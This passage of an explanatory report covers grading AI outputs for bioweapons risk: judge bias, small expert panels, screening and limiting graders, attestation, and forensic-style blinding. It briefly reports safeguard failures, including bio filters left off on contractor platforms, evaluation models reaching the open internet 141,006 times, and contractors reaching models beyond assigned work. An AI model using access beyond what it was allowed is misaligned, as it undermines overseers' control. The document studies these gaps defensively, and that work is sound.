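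Subtracting a fixed number from the judge's scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the error varies. In the defence conversations, it averaged 17 points where the judge's verdict was "safe" and 40 where it was "unsafe". A correction based on the safe conversations would leave the unsafe ones looking 23 points better than the experts thought they were. The 40 is a rough figure because there were only eight unsafe conversations, but overrating a conversation is more worrying than underrating it.

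Jin and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction for harm, which converts each judge score into an estimated expert score while keeping the scores in order. It lowered the models' average harm scores from between 69 and 78 to between about 52 and 56. The method is sensible, but it was based on only 50 expert-graded answers. A team using it for a release decision should have experts grade many more answers near the limit.

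A judge can also distort a ranking by favouring or penalising one family of models. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm of answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges did. For the other families, the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The 12 models' average harm scores lay within 8.6 points of each other, so this bias alone could change their order. The defence ranking is much more reliable, since the scores ranged over 39 points and the main judge's ranking almost exactly matched that of the five other judges.

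An automated judge can do most of the grading needed to rank models if it comes from outside the model families it compares, or if several judges share the grading. Experts need only check that the ranking holds on a sample. Jin and colleagues use their judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Applying a danger threshold requires graders who know what it refers to. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

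The best judge of the lower threshold may be someone who has trained beginners in a laboratory and knows where they fail. A leading specialist may have forgotten which steps are difficult. Very few people are qualified to judge the higher threshold, because the grader has to know what leading specialists contribute that a good doctoral scientist can't.

Evaluators can make grading easier by asking for a comparison instead of a judgement against a threshold. If graders score work by specialists and by model-assisted generalists without knowing which is which, they only have to recognise which work is better, not decide what a 6 out of 10 means in practice. But the graders must be able to recognise the specialists' advantage, and someone must still decide how small the gap can get before the model counts as dangerous.

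### What companies do

Anthropic has used both outside and in-house graders. In its 2025 trial on planning the acquisition of a biological weapon, Deloitte scored the plans, which at least kept the grading separate from the company whose model was being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled a panel with experience in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower.

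These experts rated their own scenarios, so they knew the work well but were not independent graders. Someone who has spent hours on a plan may judge it kindly, or may blame the model when their own prompts were poor. Anthropic reports that the experts considered the scenarios largely feasible. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The two results can't be compared directly, because the people, the tasks and possibly the graders were different.

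The crop-disease exercise with the same model was better designed for comparing teams, because the same independent specialists graded all five. The two teams with plant specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. The plant specialists did notice a trade-off that the model had missed, which arises when several resistance genes act on connected pathways. A grader without that background would probably not have known to give credit for it.

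Anthropic ran two scenarios with 16 participants each for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. One was on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was on rare earths. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, a team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report. Anthropic also found subtle errors of judgement throughout the model's work, such as citing papers only loosely relevant to the topic and treating small variations on existing work as new. A grader who didn't know the papers would probably miss both problems.

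Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario. These answers are useful but weak evidence of what the model added, because the same people did not also attempt the task without it. The graders' estimate of how long the reports would have taken without the model has the same weakness.

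Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have changed the decision. Without that explanation, outsiders who know that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility still can't tell whether a 5 would have been alarming. Better graders wouldn't help much with this problem, because choosing the threshold is the company's job. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

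Some of OpenAI's recent tests avoid the need for a grader. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the correct answers come from real experiments that the model can't have read about. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately the methods predict held-out results and grades their novelty separately.

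Both tests are exploratory, and 21 results are very few. The tests also measure skills that might matter for weapons work, but they don't show whether a particular plan would succeed. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind has relied more heavily than either of the other two companies on questions that software can mark. This removes most disagreement between graders, but also most of the long answers that need expert judgement.

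### When a verdict rests on three people

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold because the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly, was badly calibrated on technical matters and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short. However, they objected that the verdict relied heavily on the subjective views of a small panel, perhaps fewer than ten people, with only three for chemistry.

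The split among the chemistry experts shows why this matters. On Anthropic's scale, their ratings amount to 3, 3 and 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result. Three ratings are also too few to show whether the 0 is unusual. When one of three experts finds the model useless, the share of all such experts who would agree could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

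The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the verdict on chemical and biological risks, although it had let outside groups examine a similar version of the model for other risks. They worried that slow expert grading would become impractical as models improved faster. This concern is reasonable, since Anthropic published system cards for at least four Mythos models between April and November 2026. The reviewers urged developers to recruit more experts and build new automated tests.

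The second suggestion is difficult because no automated test yet measures the judgement on which the verdict depends. Anthropic ran two automated tests aimed at the higher threshold. In one, the model analysed and designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 skilled people. In the other, the model predicted which altered virus shells would package properly. Both tests have measurable answers, so they need no expert grader. But a model could do very well on them and still choose a hopeless project, or fail to detect that its plan depended on an invented figure.

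For now, then, grading has to depend heavily on expert opinion, and a larger panel would make it more reliable. But recruiting one is slow and exposes more people to the material. The existing experts could first grade each other's scenarios. If each of the three chemists had rated one scenario, having all of them rate all three would produce nine ratings without adding anyone to the panel. If the expert who gave a 0 also scored the other two scenarios far below their authors' ratings, the disagreement would come mostly from that grader. If all three gave that expert's scenario a low score, the model had probably been of little use there, though it would be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether the task or the prompting was the cause.

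## Screening graders and limiting what they can see

Every grader added to a panel is one more person with access to dangerous outputs. Graders often see more than the public could get from the same model. In a capability test, they may read answers from a version that never refuses, and they read them alongside a rubric. The rubric can be more hazardous than the answers, because a model's protocol may be full of mistakes while the rubric shows which steps are right. A list of critical failures, like the 18 in Anthropic's virology test, is also a list of mistakes to avoid.

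If each of n graders independently has a probability p of leaking or misusing the material, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If p is one in a thousand, the risk is 1% with 10 graders and about 10% with 100. With 50,000 graders, even a p of one in 100,000 gives a risk of 39%. Nobody knows the real value of p, so these figures only show how the risk grows as the number of graders increases. Screening lowers p, and limiting what each grader can see reduces the damage when screening fails.

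### Eleven months without filters

In its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026), Anthropic described a large lapse of this kind affecting its human-feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate the answers. Most of this work is unrelated to weapons, but it gives people the same kind of access that a grader gets.

Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological misuse in May 2025, but the filters did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

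The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so no reviewer received a warning.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic judged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for, individuals or small groups with limited resources. It also conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with a vendor.

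Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed manual vetting of anyone exempt from the filters as one of the company's protections. At the time, tens of thousands of people Anthropic had not vetted were working without the filters. Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to "low" and admitted that it had not considered the feedback platforms.

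After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the messages people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, but a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

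The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point of this review, because Anthropic thought an attacker could have obtained a red-teaming job as cover. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 57% chance of including any of them. Even reading all 378 might not have revealed the misuse, because a red-teamer is paid to ask for dangerous material and the transcript can't show whether the person also wanted it for another purpose. The review also couldn't catch any misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

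Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasons that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long use is riskier but doubts that short use is safe, because someone who has solved every problem but one may need only one good answer.

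A person could also carry out a long project through many short conversations. Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because, as ai.rud.is explains, requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to work on a weapon. The same reasoning applies to contractors who averaged 2,700 exchanges.

Anthropic is probably right about the outcome, but Mowshowitz gives a better reason: very few people want to do this, and those who do face many other barriers. The review is less reassuring than its numbers make it seem.

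More worrying than the lapse itself is the possibility that other safeguards have failed too. Anthropic wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and points to another case in which models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. In a separate incident, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors gained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

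### Checking people

A background check can confirm a grader's identity, qualifications and work history, and can reveal a criminal record, but it is much worse at detecting intentions. Scientific standing doesn't make up for this, because the people best able to judge a weapons protocol are also best able to use one. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

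Because attackers are rare, stricter checks can reject mostly honest applicants, just as graders looking for rare dangerous outputs can flag mostly safe ones. Suppose one of 1,000 applicants means harm and a check wrongly rejects 5% of honest people. It will turn away about 50 honest applicants to stop at most one attacker. A vendor hiring for general feedback work could probably manage without those applicants, but an evaluation team that needs a specialist in one family of viruses may have only a few candidates in the world, some of them in countries whose records it can't check.

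The feedback-platform case also shows the danger of leaving screening to a vendor without checking the result. A developer could set a minimum standard in the contract, audit a sample of the vendor's files, and exempt people from the filters only after its own staff have approved them by name. Approving 50,000 people this way would be slow, but very few of them probably needed unfiltered answers about biology.

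Government security clearance involves a deeper investigation and adds legal penalties for disclosure. But it often takes months and is mostly limited to a country's own citizens. A company that releases several frontier models a year can't wait for a new panel to be cleared each time, so it has to recruit graders and get them cleared before it needs them. Cleared graders also can't always explain their verdicts to the rest of the evaluation team.

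Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, shows a way to narrow that divide. NNSA specialists tested Claude in a classified setting, then drew up a list of warning signs at a level of classification that let Anthropic's engineers see it, so they could share their criteria without sharing the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to help build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it announced in August 2025. But the engineers have to trust the list, since they can't compare it with the classified knowledge behind it.

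This arrangement would be harder to apply to biology. Governments control much of the sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons, but a great deal of hazardous biological knowledge is in published papers and known to university researchers who have never held a clearance.

### Giving each grader less

The simplest limit is to give graders fixed outputs instead of a live model, so that they see only what those outputs contain. Mowshowitz's worry is that graders with a live model can ask it about whatever they personally don't know. Fixed outputs are enough for most scoring, including for the plans and protocols from an uplift trial and the answers from a safeguard test.

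Saved transcripts are not enough for expert red-teaming, in which the specialist has to challenge the model and see whether it can correct its mistakes. A protocol with one wrong quantity might be useless, or the model might fix it after one follow-up question, and someone reading only the transcript can't tell which. A team can limit live access to a few well-screened experts and give everyone else the transcripts.

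Splitting a task goes further, by giving each grader only part of an answer. This works well for rubrics that award a point for each correct step, but badly for questions about the whole answer. A grader who saw only the measuring step of the misordered pH-meter instructions would find nothing wrong with it. Splitting also hides errors that carry over between steps, such as a yield too small for the next step. Someone who sees the whole answer still has to judge whether the parts fit together.

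How a team assigns the parts also affects how much of a procedure each grader sees. Suppose many answers to one question each have five stages, and graders receive stages at random. After ten parts, a grader has about a 52% chance of having seen all five stages, and after twenty parts about 94%. The parts come from different answers, but together they may still describe the whole procedure. Keeping each grader on one stage prevents this, but the team then needs more graders, and a harsh grader will mark down one stage throughout, which could make the model look weak at that stage when it isn't.

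A secure room with no phones, no outside network and no way to copy text makes it hard to carry off a long protocol, but does little to stop an expert from remembering a single fact. It also excludes people who can't travel, and it makes searching difficult. Graders need to search because one of their main tasks is to judge whether an answer adds anything to what is easily found. Searching from an ordinary computer leaves a record of revealing queries with an outside company, while an isolated room may have no search at all. A stored collection of papers and web pages is a workable compromise, but facts missing from it will seem harder to find than they are.

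Logging lets a team investigate misuse afterwards and may deter people who know about the logs, but it doesn't block misuse. It only works if the log keeps running when something else breaks. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, one setting controlled both the filter and its record, so when the filter failed, the record that would have shown the failure stopped too. A safer design would run the two separately and regularly send a harmless test message that the filter should catch, so that a missing entry raises an alarm. The drawbacks of logs are that they keep the dangerous text for longer and in one more place, and that they record what graders do all day, which graders may reasonably dislike.

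Harmless proxy tasks avoid most of these problems by replacing the hazardous material with something similar but safe. Anthropic's exercises on crop disease and on viruses that infect bacteria work roughly this way, and far more people can grade them. However, a model's performance on a proxy may not predict its performance on weapons tasks. It may do better on a harmless virus than on a dangerous one because the literature on the harmless virus is large and open. It may also refuse the dangerous request and answer the harmless one, so proxies are a poor test of safeguards.

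Proxies are probably most useful before the real grading begins. A team can train candidates on them and drop those who grade inaccurately before anyone sees dangerous material, so the rejected candidates never become a security risk.

### Secret rubrics and outside checks

Caution about dangerous information limits what outsiders can check as well as what graders can see. McCaslin and colleagues note that publishing test details can create "information/attention hazards", and they cite guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. An attention hazard arises when publication draws notice to a dangerous idea, even one already public. A published rubric can create both kinds of hazard because it identifies the important steps and gives the correct version of each.

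Without the rubric and the test items, though, an outsider can't tell whether the questions were relevant, whether the scoring key was correct, or whether a low score reflects a weak model or an unreasonable rubric. Secrecy can also extend to harmless information. The range of possible scores, which Ho and Berg found missing from Anthropic's acquisition trial, would not help anyone make a weapon. The number of graders, how they were chosen and how often they disagreed are usually just as safe to publish.

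Partial redaction can also leave readers uncertain. In August, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted its caveats on six. As ai.rud.is points out, readers can't tell which six. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means outsiders can't fully rely on any of the ten.

McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that really are hazardous. The developer omits the details from its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. They mark the items in their reporting standard that are most likely to need attestation, and allow it for other items when publication would be against the public interest.

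A useful attestation would cover whether the items match the threat, whether the scoring key is correct, whether the reviewer regraded a sample and got similar results, and whether the developer removed anything it could safely have published. It should also disclose what the developer withheld from the reviewer. Without these details, a statement such as "We have reviewed the rubric" would tell readers almost nothing.

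Parts of this already happen in other areas of AI safety. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version. Neither report was about biology, where the withheld text would be more dangerous and METR might need different experts.

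A reviewer with private access can still publicly disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public materials and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. That is encouraging, because an attestation from a reviewer who could only approve would be worthless. But the developer still decides what to share, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

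Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out. Anthropic instead had Claude Mythos 5 compare one section of the draft with internal documents and messages. The resulting review criticized the company for, among other things, completely redacting an informative incident when it could have published an abstracted version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair. This kind of check is useful for catching excessive redaction and exposes the material to no additional people, but it isn't independent because the model is the developer's own.

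Third parties also add to the problem that attestation is meant to solve, because they increase the number of people with access. After incidents in partners' testing environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reviewing biological rubrics would require at least as much care. A small team could check most of what matters by reading the rubric and a sample of answers at the developer's site, without holding copies.

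## Writing the rubric and blinding the graders

Expert graders can still give unreliable verdicts if they are scoring different things or know something that biases them. A good rubric gets them all to score the same things. Blinding hides information from them that could sway a verdict but isn't evidence for it, such as the model's name.

### One score or several

The three experts who graded answers for Li and colleagues agreed less on overall harm than on executability or net-new risk, perhaps because they weighted the parts differently. Suppose two graders both rate an answer 4 for executability and 1 for net-new risk. If one gives executability three-quarters of the weight and the other gives net-new risk three-quarters, their overall scores will be 3.25 and 1.75. Someone who saw only those scores would think the graders disagreed about the answer's executability or net-new risk.

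A formula avoids this by giving everyone the same weights. When Li and colleagues combined each expert's separate scores with their formula, the average weighted kappa was 0.85, compared with 0.57 for the overall scores. The 0.85 probably overstates the experts' agreement, because the formula also multiplies by the severity of the question, which a committee of three language models had set in advance and which was therefore the same for all three experts. A formula also can't show which weights are right.

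The wording of the scales may also explain some of the gap. The levels for executability and net-new risk describe things a grader can look for. For example, level 2 for executability means that critical gaps block a partly formed plan, and level 3 for net-new risk means that an attacker would otherwise have needed a professional background and days of effort. The overall scale has only labels such as "minor harm" and "moderate harm". A fairer test would describe the overall levels just as concretely, but that is hard to do without breaking harm into parts, which is a reason to score the parts separately.

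Li and colleagues' experts checked whether each answer was correct but did not score correctness separately, so errors lowered the executability score. A separate score would be useful because a user can notice a missing step and ask the model to fill it in, but may not notice a wrong value until the procedure fails. "Calibrate with suitable buffers, then take a reading" would score high for correctness and low for executability, while the instructions that calibrate the pH meter against tap water would score low for both.

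Averaging over steps can also hide one fatal error among nine correct steps. To prevent this, the automated version of the method writes a ten-item checklist for each question and marks some items as "blockers", without which the procedure would fail. An answer that fails a blocker can't score high for executability, however good the rest is. With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa with the experts on executability was 0.76, compared with 0.55 when it scored answers directly. RAND found that elaborate methods seldom helped, but its judges already had checklists written for each question.

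A rubric should also tell graders what to ignore, such as safety warnings. Li and colleagues added safety warnings to harmful answers without changing the harmful content, and the average StrongREJECT score fell by 54%. When they changed critical values so that the procedures would no longer work, it fell by only 15%. Those scores came from a language model, but a person could also mistake a cautious tone for a safe answer.

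### Why fact-checking takes so long

Each of the 173 answers took an average of 1.47 hours to grade, plus 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review. Grading and review took about 470 hours in total if the 1.47 hours covers all three experts' work, or about 980 if each expert spent that long.

Before scoring each answer, the experts read it and the request, checked the facts, and worked out what a person following the answer would do and where they would get stuck. Li and colleagues call fact-checking the most time-consuming step but don't report what share of the hours it took. The experts had to search scientific literature, patents and the web, and separate workable harmful content from invented science and harmless alternatives.

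A team could save hours by having one expert check the facts for all the graders. But any error that expert missed would affect every grade, and the graders' close agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was. A shared check makes sense for answers clearly far from the danger threshold, but separate checks are worth the time for answers near it.

The experts had to turn the harmful content of each answer into an "action guide" of at least 200 words, then identify what would stop it from working. This step is a poor fit for real weapons material. If each expert did this for every answer, they wrote 519 guides, and some may have been more useful to an attacker than the model's own text. Marking the gaps on the original answer would provide much of the same benefit without creating as much hazardous material.

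Li and colleagues don't say whether graders saw one another's scores during the reviews, or whether they calculated agreement before or after the reviews. If graders revised their scores after seeing one another's, the published agreement would be too high.

### How context sways experts

Much of the evidence on blinding comes from forensic science. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides, largely by judgement, whether the same finger made both. Like someone grading AI outputs about weapons, the examiner usually has no answer key.

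The psychologist Itiel Dror proposed testing whether background information could change fingerprint examiners' verdicts. Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain it could not. He urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, but they ran the experiment anyway. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months but did not know when.

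A colleague gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier in a real case, but said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again declared a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

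Five examiners are too few to show how common the effect is, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The study also had no control group of examiners who judged their old cases again without the misleading story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners given the same evidence twice changed their conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more changes out of five would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The two studies used different prints, but inconsistency alone is still an unlikely explanation.

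The story was also unusually strong, since it practically told the examiners the answer. It is reasonable to doubt a match after hearing that it is a famous mistake. But people consult an expert to learn something new from the evidence. An expert who just repeats the background information adds nothing, yet appears to confirm it.

Weaker context probably matters mainly in difficult cases. In earlier experiments by the same group, emotional context made students more likely to see a match between ambiguous fingerprints but had little effect on clear ones. For weapons grading, this suggests blinding matters most for answers near the danger threshold, which are also most likely to affect a release decision.

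### The Mayfield case

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, covers the actual Madrid error. A computer search of the FBI's fingerprint database picked out the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match for one found on evidence from the bombings. On 19 March 2004, the FBI identified him as the source. It arrested him on 6 May and released him on 20 May, the day after Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

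When the FBI's examiners made the match, they did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist, according to the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*. Neither fact could therefore have prejudiced them at that point. Both probably contributed later to the examiners' failure to reconsider the match properly after the Spanish police questioned it.

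One major cause was that the two men's prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten features in roughly the same places. Another was that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. They marked five features in the blurred print from Madrid that matched nothing on Daoud's finger. None of the five were among the seven features the first examiner had marked before the computer search. Mayfield's clear print had apparently led the examiners to see details that weren't in the blurred one.

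Two other FBI examiners, who both knew what the first had concluded, then agreed with the match. One later admitted that his respect for his colleagues had biased his review. A panel of outside experts blamed the error on this lack of independence, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that it was the cause. The examiner who formally verified the match had left no notes and declined an interview. The office also pointed out that a court-appointed expert, who had no reason to protect the FBI, had made the same mistake, but this argument is weakened by the fact that he or she also knew the FBI's conclusion.

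Graders who have read an answer key can read its steps into an answer that omits them. For example, someone who has just read the full pH procedure may give "calibrate with suitable buffers, then take a reading" credit for a rinse and a second buffer that it never mentions. An expert may do this even without a key, because people who know a procedure well fill in missing steps automatically.

### Linear sequential unmasking

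Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a way to prevent backward reasoning, called linear sequential unmasking. It extends a method from 2008 for interpreting DNA evidence. In fingerprint work, it goes like this:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, without seeing the suspect's, and writes down its features.
2. The examiner records a judgement of the print and how confident they are in it.
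3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, followed by any other relevant information in a fixed order.
4. The examiner may revise the earlier judgement within set limits, and logs every change.

The last step allows some changes so that examiners can correct early mistakes, but limits them so that they can't freely rewrite the record to fit the new information. Recording confidence at the start lets a reviewer see whether a change involved a detail the examiner had doubted or one that had seemed certain.

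Dror and a colleague later expanded the method to other kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the expert should first see the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing anything else about the death. The expert never receives information that the task doesn't require. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, summarises a tool that helps laboratories apply these criteria to real cases.

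The FBI adopted similar rules after the Mayfield case. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners must finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. If they later notice something else in the crime-scene print, they must mark it on a second photograph. Under this rule, the five false features in the Madrid print would have stood out as late additions.

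### Objections to blinding

Blinded graders still need context. They can't judge an answer without the request, and may also need earlier parts of the conversation or the scenario's assumptions about the attacker's equipment. Linear sequential unmasking allows for this by delaying relevant information instead of withholding it. The delay matters because useful information can also bias people. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) gives the example of suspects' prints, which examiners need but should not see first. Experts should never see information that is irrelevant to the task, but Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

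Blinding can also take a lot of work. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General's office recommended that the FBI slip decoys into a small share of all verifications, so that the second examiner could never assume the prints matched. Staff found realistic decoys difficult and slow to prepare. The FBI instead decided to use blind verification mainly where a conclusion rests on a single print. The blind verifications include some cases in which the first examiner found no match or could not decide, so the second examiner still can't assume a match.

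The size of the effect is also in dispute. Dror maintains that experts are as easy to bias as novices, but other tests have found a weaker effect in fingerprint specialists than in laypeople. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, argue that the research on fingerprint examiners' decisions is still thin. They write that blind and open verification could differ significantly in their potential for error, yet current US standards accept both. Bécue and Champod (2022), in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, cite evidence that it helps to have several people judge the same prints independently.

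None of this shows how much blinding would improve weapons grading, where graders read long texts instead of comparing images. But replacing a model's name with a code takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile even if the benefit is small. Writing realistic decoy answers about weapons takes much more work, so decoys would have to improve grading more to be worthwhile.

Just warning graders about bias is even easier, but it probably won't work. Four of the five examiners in Dror's experiment changed their verdicts despite instructions to ignore the story. Dror argues that willpower doesn't work against bias and that trying to suppress bias can make it worse.

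### What to hide from graders

An evaluation team should hide at least five things:

| Information | How it could sway a grader | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and version | The grader may expect a newer model to be more dangerous | Use random codes and mix models within each batch |
| The trial arm | The grader may expect better work from people who had a chatbot | Have everyone submit work in the same template |
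| The release deadline | The grader may avoid a verdict that would cause a delay | Keep release staff away from graders and set a steady workload |
| The automated judge's score | The grader may drift towards it | Remove the score and mix flagged and passed outputs |
| Other graders' verdicts | The grader may defer to a respected colleague | Collect final scores before any discussion |

The best evidence for hiding the automated judge's score from graders comes from *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches, each with a similarity score that supposedly came from a computer. The scores were random, but participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. A grader who relies on an automated judge's score can no longer serve as a check on it, even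 though using the score can be reasonable because it carries some information.

Removing the score isn't enough if graders see only flagged outputs, because they will soon work out why those outputs were chosen. A team also needs a random sample of passed outputs to measure misses, and mixing that sample into the same batch as the flagged outputs solves this problem.

The deadline matters because experts tend to favour whoever hired them. Dror describes research in which experts reached different conclusions about the same evidence depending on which side of a legal case had hired them. A company's own staff have at least as much reason to hope for a result that suits the company, and outside consultants may hope for another contract.

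### Grading one answer step by step

Linear sequential unmasking needs some adaptation for weapons grading, but its order still works:

1. The grader reads the request and the answer without the checklist. They note what the answer actually tells the user to do and where someone would get stuck, then record a provisional executability score and their confidence in it.
2. The grader opens the checklist, checks the facts, and scores correctness and executability. They log any change to the provisional score and give the reason.
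3. The grader searches for the same information elsewhere and scores net-new risk. This comes after executability because a clear published account could lead the grader to fill in gaps in the model's answer.
4. If the scenario assumes particular skills or equipment, the grader learns about them now and logs any further changes.
5. The grader submits the final scores. Only then may they see another grader's verdict or discuss the answer.

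The first step adds a few minutes to a task that may take more than an hour, and it leaves a useful record. If a grader's scores often rise after they open the checklist, they may be giving credit for things the answers don't contain. The rise could also be legitimate if the checklist shows that a step the grader thought was missing isn't necessary. The reasons graders log should help distinguish the two cases.

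Experts who rate their own red-teaming sessions can't be blinded, because they already know what blinding would hide. A team can keep their ratings and also give the transcript to a second, blinded expert. If the two scores differ widely, the team should find out whether the first expert saw something that the transcript doesn't show.

### What graders can work out anyway

A grader who has read hundreds of a model's answers may recognise it by its headings, recurring phrases or the way it ends a reply. In an uplift trial, polished prose may reveal which participants had a chatbot. Software can standardise fonts, headings and bullet points and remove phrases in which a model names itself. It shouldn't paraphrase the answers, because that could correct an error, introduce a new one or make a vague instruction more precise.

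A team can measure how well its blinding worked by asking graders to guess which model or trial arm each answer came from after they have submitted their scores. If a trial has 60 submissions, half from each arm, random guessing would get about 30 right. A grader who gets 45 right is clearly picking up on some difference between the arms. That difference may be quality rather than style, since a grader might correctly assume that the better plans came from people with a chatbot, so the team should also ask for the reason behind each guess. Asking before scoring would draw graders' attention to the source of each answer, which the team wants them to ignore.

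Blinding also can't hide from graders that they are reading about weapons, and many will guess that a sudden pile of urgent work means a release is near. A steady flow of work, including older answers, makes the timing harder to guess.

### Who should manage the masking

The best person to hold the list that links the codes to the models is probably a coordinator who already has access to the material, so that the team doesn't add another person just for this. The coordinator should not be a grader, or anyone whose bonus or schedule depends on the release. The coordinator assigns the work, releases information in the agreed order, and opens the list only after all the scores are final.

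The FBI's blind verification procedure offers a model for blinding graders. Supervisors, not the original examiner, choose the verifier, and they pick someone from another team who is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

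Software can do much of the blinding. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police system that identifies each case only by a number and prevents examiners from opening a colleague's version. It shows the suspect's print only after the examiner has finished analysing the mark. A person doing the same job might forget to hide something or let a hint slip in conversation. But a team should test the software regularly with an ordinary grader's account, because administrators may be able to see the hidden information themselves and so not notice when it leaks to graders.

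### The value of a blind second grader

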